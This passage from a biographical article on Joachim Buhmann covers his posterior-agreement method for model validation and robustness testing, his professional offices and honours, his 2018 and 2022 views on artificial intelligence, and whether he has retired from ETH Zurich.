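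Older criteria for choosing a model, such as those of Akaike and Schwarz, subtract a penalty for each adjustable parameter from a measure of how well the model explains the data. They require a probability model of the data. Buhmann objected that the data are often far more complicated than the answer. A hundred items have 4,950 pairwise dissimilarities, and estimating how all of those vary would take many more samples than sorting the items into groups. Posterior agreement depends only on the variation that changes the answer.

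The method still relies on substantial assumptions of its own. The two samples must come from the same source and differ only by chance. If they contain different items, the user has to match items across the samples, for example by nearest neighbours, and poor matches look like noise. Most users have only one pair of samples, so they also rely on an assumption from physics that one large system behaves like the average of many. The score measures only whether a result repeats, and a miscalibrated instrument that distorts both samples in the same way will also produce structure that repeats very well.

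The computation is also hard, because the sums run over every possible answer. One such problem is to choose two separate groups of ten nodes each from a network of a hundred, so that the links between them have the smallest total weight. It has more than 10²⁵ possible answers. Buhmann and colleagues calculated the average of log Z for this problem in the limit of very large networks with random weights, and for a related assignment problem. In both they found a phase transition at a critical β, below which a vast number of answers contribute to the sum and above which a few of the best answers dominate. The same mathematics let them work out which β gives the best agreement, and the result supported a peak seen in earlier clustering experiments.

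The proof for networks requires groups much larger than log n and much smaller than n^(2/7)/√(log n), where n is the number of nodes. At a million nodes both limits are about 14, so the theorem applies only to far larger networks. For ordinary data sets, users must estimate the sums by random sampling or by approximations like those from Bonn.

### Testing classifiers on altered images

In the work described so far, the two samples differ only by chance. Carvalho, Rodríguez and colleagues (2025), with Buhmann as last author, deliberately made them differ through covariate shift, in which the inputs change but the correct labels stay the same, as when a program trained on daylight photographs has to work at dusk. Researchers usually measure robustness to such shifts by the drop in accuracy. Their paper, *Rethinking Robustness in Machine Learning*, argues that accuracy was designed to measure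 performance and is a poor substitute for a measure of robustness.

For a classifier the sums are easy. It labels each image separately, so the sum over all possible labellings splits into one small sum per image. With K classes, and an original image x′ and its altered version x″, the score is the average over all images of

log( K Σ_k p(k|x′) p(k|x″) )

at the β that makes this average largest. It lies between 0 and log K, which is 3.32 bits for ten classes. No correct labels appear in the formula, so one can compute it for images that nobody has labelled.

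Carvalho and colleagues tried the score on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, on the larger ImageNet collection, and on DiagViB-6, a test suite in which researchers can vary properties such as hue, size and position separately. The shifts included adversarial attacks, small changes to an image calculated to mislead the classifier. They found that posterior agreement separated robust from fragile models more clearly than measures based on accuracy. (Their plots leave out the constant K and the division by the number of images, so the plotted values do not run from 0 to log K and depend on the size of the test set.)

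A simple calculation suggests why the agreement score is more sensitive than accuracy. Suppose a ten-class classifier gives its top label probability q and divides the rest equally among the other nine. If an alteration changes the top label on one image in ten, accuracy falls by at most ten percentage points. The agreement score penalises each change heavily when q is high, so the highest possible score, reached at q ≈ 0.95, falls by almost a quarter, from 3.32 to 2.54 bits. If the top label changes on one image in a hundred, the highest possible score falls by about 0.11 bits.

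Because the score is computed without labels, it does not detect consistent errors. A classifier that calls a dog a cat both before and after the alteration loses nothing, and one that confidently answers "cat" to every picture gets the full 3.32 bits. Buhmann's original communication scheme would expose the second classifier, because renumbering the images would leave its answers unchanged and the receiver could only guess which message the sender had chosen. The short formula does not detect this because its derivation assumes that different renumberings lead to unrelated sets of answers. A high score therefore means little without a check of the classifier's accuracy on at least some labelled images.

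### Brain scans and radiotherapy

Carvalho and colleagues cite Entrack, a 2021 method for tracing nerve fibres in brain scans, as an earlier use of posterior agreement. Tracing programs follow a fibre in small steps and choose a direction at each one. The measurements are noisy, and a single wrong turn can connect two brain regions that are not linked. A program that always takes the most likely direction will produce clean-looking paths that may change with the next scan, while one that gives too much probability to unlikely directions will lose the fibre. Choosing the temperature means balancing these two errors, as in the example with four answers.

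The CSAuthors bibliography lists at least 277 papers by Buhmann between 1988 and 2024. The two from 2024 deal with movement in medical images. One presents CPT-DIR, a method for aligning scans in radiotherapy, where breathing can move a tumour between images. Classic methods use a grid of voxels (three-dimensional pixels), whereas CPT-DIR treats the movement as continuous in space and time. The other paper, on CPT-Interp, applies the same idea to filling in missing images between scans.

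## Professional offices, honours, public statements and current position

Buhmann joined the technical committee of DAGM, the German Association for Pattern Recognition, in 1995, three years after he took up his chair in Bonn. DAGM runs a yearly conference on pattern recognition, image processing and computer vision, and gives prizes for research, doctoral theses and conference papers. According to DAGM, the conference continues a long series of symposia and has been called the German Conference on Pattern Recognition (GCPR) since 2013, when it was renamed because it had become more international.

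The technical committee supports DAGM's executive board. It suggests research topics, advises on the conference and maintains contact with other scientific institutions. Under the rules in DAGM's *Technical Committee*, the general meeting elects at most seven members to three-year terms, and a member can stand for immediate re-election only once. An ordinary member can serve six years in a row, and the committee's speaker can serve nine.

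The short biography *Joachim Buhmann* lists him as a committee member "since 1995", but he is not one of the seven present members. The biography is undated but was probably written between October 2003 and 2012, because it mentions his move to Zurich in October 2003 and uses a journal title that the publisher changed in 2012. If the present limits already applied then, he must have left the committee at least once and come back.

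DAGM held its 21st symposium in Bonn in September 1999. Buhmann edited the proceedings with Wolfgang Förstner, Annett Faber and Petko Faber, according to the computer science bibliography DBLP. Förstner worked at the same university as Buhmann on photogrammetry, the science of taking measurements from photographs.

DAGM's *Founding Members* lists twenty people, including Buhmann and Helge Ritter, another of Schulten's doctoral students in Munich. If DAGM held one symposium a year, the first took place in about 1979, when Buhmann was twenty and six years from his diploma. So the list probably records the people who later turned an existing working group into a formal association.

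DAGM made Buhmann an honorary member at GCPR 2016 in Hannover. DAGM's *Honorary Members* lists only twelve people since 1992. Buhmann was the eleventh, and the twelfth, Reinhard Koch of the University of Kiel, was not added until 2025. The list gives no reasons for the choices, but nine of the twelve are also founding members, which suggests that long service to the society is an important factor. Buhmann is the only one listed at an institution outside Germany.

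### Journals, research funding and academies

The same short biography lists Buhmann as a board member of *IEEE Transactions on Neural Networks* and *IEEE Transactions on Image Processing*, again without dates. The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), an international engineering society, publishes both. Board members typically choose the referees for a submitted paper and recommend whether to accept it. Buhmann had published on the subjects of both journals since his years in Munich and Bonn.

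The Swiss National Science Foundation (SNSF), a major public funder of research in Switzerland, elected Buhmann to its research council in December 2016. The council evaluates research proposals and makes the funding decisions, and it has up to 100 members, according to the SNSF. Buhmann was due to take office on 1 September 2017 in the division for mathematics, natural sciences and engineering, the SNSF (2016) announced. His field on the council was data science. The four members leaving the division had covered organic chemistry, environmental sciences, information technology and particle physics, so the division was also adjusting its range of subjects. Buhmann was still on the council in July 2022, according to the biography in IRDTA's *DeepLearn 2022 Summer*, the programme of a summer school at which he taught.

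In 2020 Buhmann became one of 23 new Fellows of the International Association for Pattern Recognition (IAPR). According to IAPR's *Fellows*, the association has given this award every two years since 1994 and limits each round to 0.25 per cent of its total membership. The citation honours Buhmann "for contributions to pattern recognition and statistical machine learning theory". Many citations in the same round name an application, such as face recognition or remote sensing. His mentions neither an application nor service to the association, so the award appears to rest on his theoretical research. *IAPR Fellows*, published by the IAPR's national member society DAGM, lists eleven recipients from DAGM's own circle. Five of them, including Buhmann, are also honorary members of DAGM.

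Buhmann is also an individual member of the Swiss Academy of Engineering Sciences (SATW). According to SATW, candidates must be experts in their field who also do particular work for the academy's aims or for the technical sciences, and existing members elect them by secret ballot. He was a member by July 2022, but the year of his election is not given. The academy has several hundred individual members and admitted 19 in 2025, so membership is much less exclusive than DAGM's honorary title. David Basin, his colleague and co-author in the computer science department, is also a member.

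### The 2018 interview on artificial intelligence

In April 2018 Buhmann gave his views on artificial intelligence in *Künstliche Intelligenz*, an interview by Berner (2018) for the Swiss business magazine *Organisator*. The magazine also announced his talk at the Digital Economic Forum in Zurich on 24 April.

Buhmann defined artificial intelligence as a description of abilities people can ascribe to a machine that decides as humans do. This definition leaves open how the machine works inside and whether it understands or feels anything. In his words, we transfer thinking to a computer. The difficulty is finding algorithms that decide sensibly even when the information is uncertain.

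He used the board game Go to show where this was already working. Go has very few rules and a finite number of moves, and a DeepMind program had learned to play it well by competing against itself. Buhmann said that a program can teach itself once its world is narrow enough. In 2018 he said that this did not yet work for finding one's way around a large city, because the situations are far more complex and often blurred. A Go program always has the exact position of the stones and, at the end, the result of the game, whereas a program in a city has to act on incomplete information and may never find out whether another choice would have been better.

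His main practical example was medicine. Berner describes a system that compares a single biopsy or electrocardiogram with a large database, calculates a prognosis and recommends the treatment with the best statistical record. Doctors can't keep up with the medical literature, and Buhmann told Berner that about half of the publications are not verifiable. The article gives no source for this figure and does not explain whether, for example, other researchers had failed to repeat the studies or the data were unavailable. If the share is anywhere near that high, a program that takes in the literature without checking it will take in its errors too. The announcement of the talk in Zurich called robust algorithm design the real unsolved challenge and said the talk would use medicine to illustrate it.

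Buhmann thought that machines evaluate facts much more precisely than doctors but cannot replace a doctor's empathy. He also expected reinforcement learning, in which a program learns a strategy by trying to maximise rewards, to massively change the teaching profession. He was more reserved about quantum computers, which use quantum-mechanical effects to calculate. When Berner asked about reports of an imminent breakthrough, Buhmann replied that many physical limitations remained and that he hardly expected a general-purpose quantum computer in the near future.

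### Why he wanted money for the humanities

Berner asked whether researchers think about the consequences of automation for work and society. Buhmann said they do, but that such planning has limited value because things have rarely turned out as people first expected. He distinguished preparing a solution for a foreseen event from finding one when something unexpected happens, and argued that the humanities train people for the second because they teach thinking in larger contexts and keep the mind flexible. He added that experience based on factual knowledge alone no longer has a value of its own.

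This argument has the advantage of not depending on any particular forecast about machines. But it supports broad education in general, and Buhmann offered no evidence that studying history or philosophy prepares people for surprises better than studying physics does.

His further reason concerned how people see themselves. When Berner asked whether *Homo sapiens* might become "*Homo obsoletus*", Buhmann said this depends on when humans define themselves as obsolete. He argued that because we regard thinking as what sets us apart from animals, we could well become obsolete once we accept that machines also make plans and carry them out. If a human being is only a "thinking machine", he said, we will lose the contest with artificial intelligence. He therefore wanted people to reflect on what they are amid a "bazaar of options" and saw investment in the humanities as a way to support that.

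His answers are in some tension. Earlier in the interview he had said that empathy and the ability to plan characterise humans from a biological and ethical point of view. If machines learn to plan, only empathy remains, and he gave no argument for why machines could never replace it. This does not undermine his case for the humanities, since the question of what people should value remains, and may become more urgent, as machines become more capable.

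### From assisting doctors to automating science

Four years later, Buhmann described a much larger role for machines in a lecture titled "Machine Learning — A Paradigm Shift in Human Thought!?", given at the summer school in Las Palmas de Gran Canaria in July 2022. In the abstract he wrote that computers can now build models too complex for humans to memorise or even understand, although humans can still control them and use their predictions. He also foresaw an automated scientific method in which algorithms design experiments, analyse the results and help to build theories. Sciences that study very complicated systems would then move from describing them to predicting them.

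Buhmann called the validation of such algorithms, and especially of their statistical correctness, the foremost challenge. This extended his concern with uncertainty from the 2018 interview to scientific research as a whole. His proposed solution started from minimum description length, the principle that the best explanation of data is the one that allows the shortest complete description of them. From this he derived a criterion for choosing a posterior, the set of probabilities that an algorithm assigns to possible answers after processing the data.

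The abstract also relates uncertainty in the input to a trade-off between rate and distortion in the output. These terms come from data compression, where the rate is the number of bits used and the distortion is the resulting error. Buhmann had dealt with the same trade-off in his early Bonn work on vector quantization. Noisy data limit how much detail a learning algorithm's answer can reliably contain. If the data support only three groups of patients, a program that reports ten has used extra bits to describe noise.

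His views on planning had moved further. In 2018 he had treated machines that plan as a possible threat to the way humans understand themselves. In 2022 he presented automated experimental design, which is a form of planning, as a goal and offered his validation strategy as a way to reach it. The abstract does not mention obsolescence or the humanities, but this is weak evidence that he had changed his mind, since he was addressing specialists in deep learning and not answering an interviewer's questions about society. He returned to the technical question on 21 September 2022 with a lecture in Oxford, "Algorithm Validation for Data Science", listed by OxTalks.

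In the Las Palmas abstract, Buhmann wrote that people can control models they do not understand, an assumption that deserves more argument than he gave it there. Checking predictions against later observations gives people some control, but only over the kinds of cases they check. A model can predict well for years and then fail when conditions change, and people who don't understand it may have no warning.

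### Whether he has retired

It is unclear whether Buhmann still holds his chair. He was born in 1959, and professors at ETH Zurich usually retire at about 65. The ETH Board appoints the university's professors and announces their departures. In May 2024 it named seven ETH Zurich professors born in 1959 or 1960 who would retire at the end of January 2025 (ETH Board, 2024). Buhmann was not among them.

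The timing of that announcement suggests an earlier date. The Board gave about eight months' notice of retirements at the end of January, between the autumn and spring semesters. If Buhmann turned 65 in the first half of 2024, he probably retired at the end of July, and the same notice would put the announcement in December 2023. The ETH Board's *14 new professors appointed at ETH Zurich and EPFL* (2023) reports eleven resignations that month, and his may have been one of them.

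The other announcements from 2024 do not settle the matter. The ETH Board's *24 new professors appointed at ETH Zurich and EPFL* (March 2024) lists three departures, all from EPFL, and its *7 new professors appointed at ETH Zurich and EPFL* (July 2024) reports only one resignation, that of a woman. The September and December announcements do not list him among the departures from ETH Zurich either.

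He may also have stayed on past 65. The ETH Board's September announcement, *22 new professors appointed at ETH Zurich and EPFL*, names the psychologist Elsbeth Stern, who was born in 1957 and was due to retire from ETH Zurich at the end of January 2025, when she would be at least 67. Buhmann published a paper on robustness in 2025, but professors often go on publishing after they retire.
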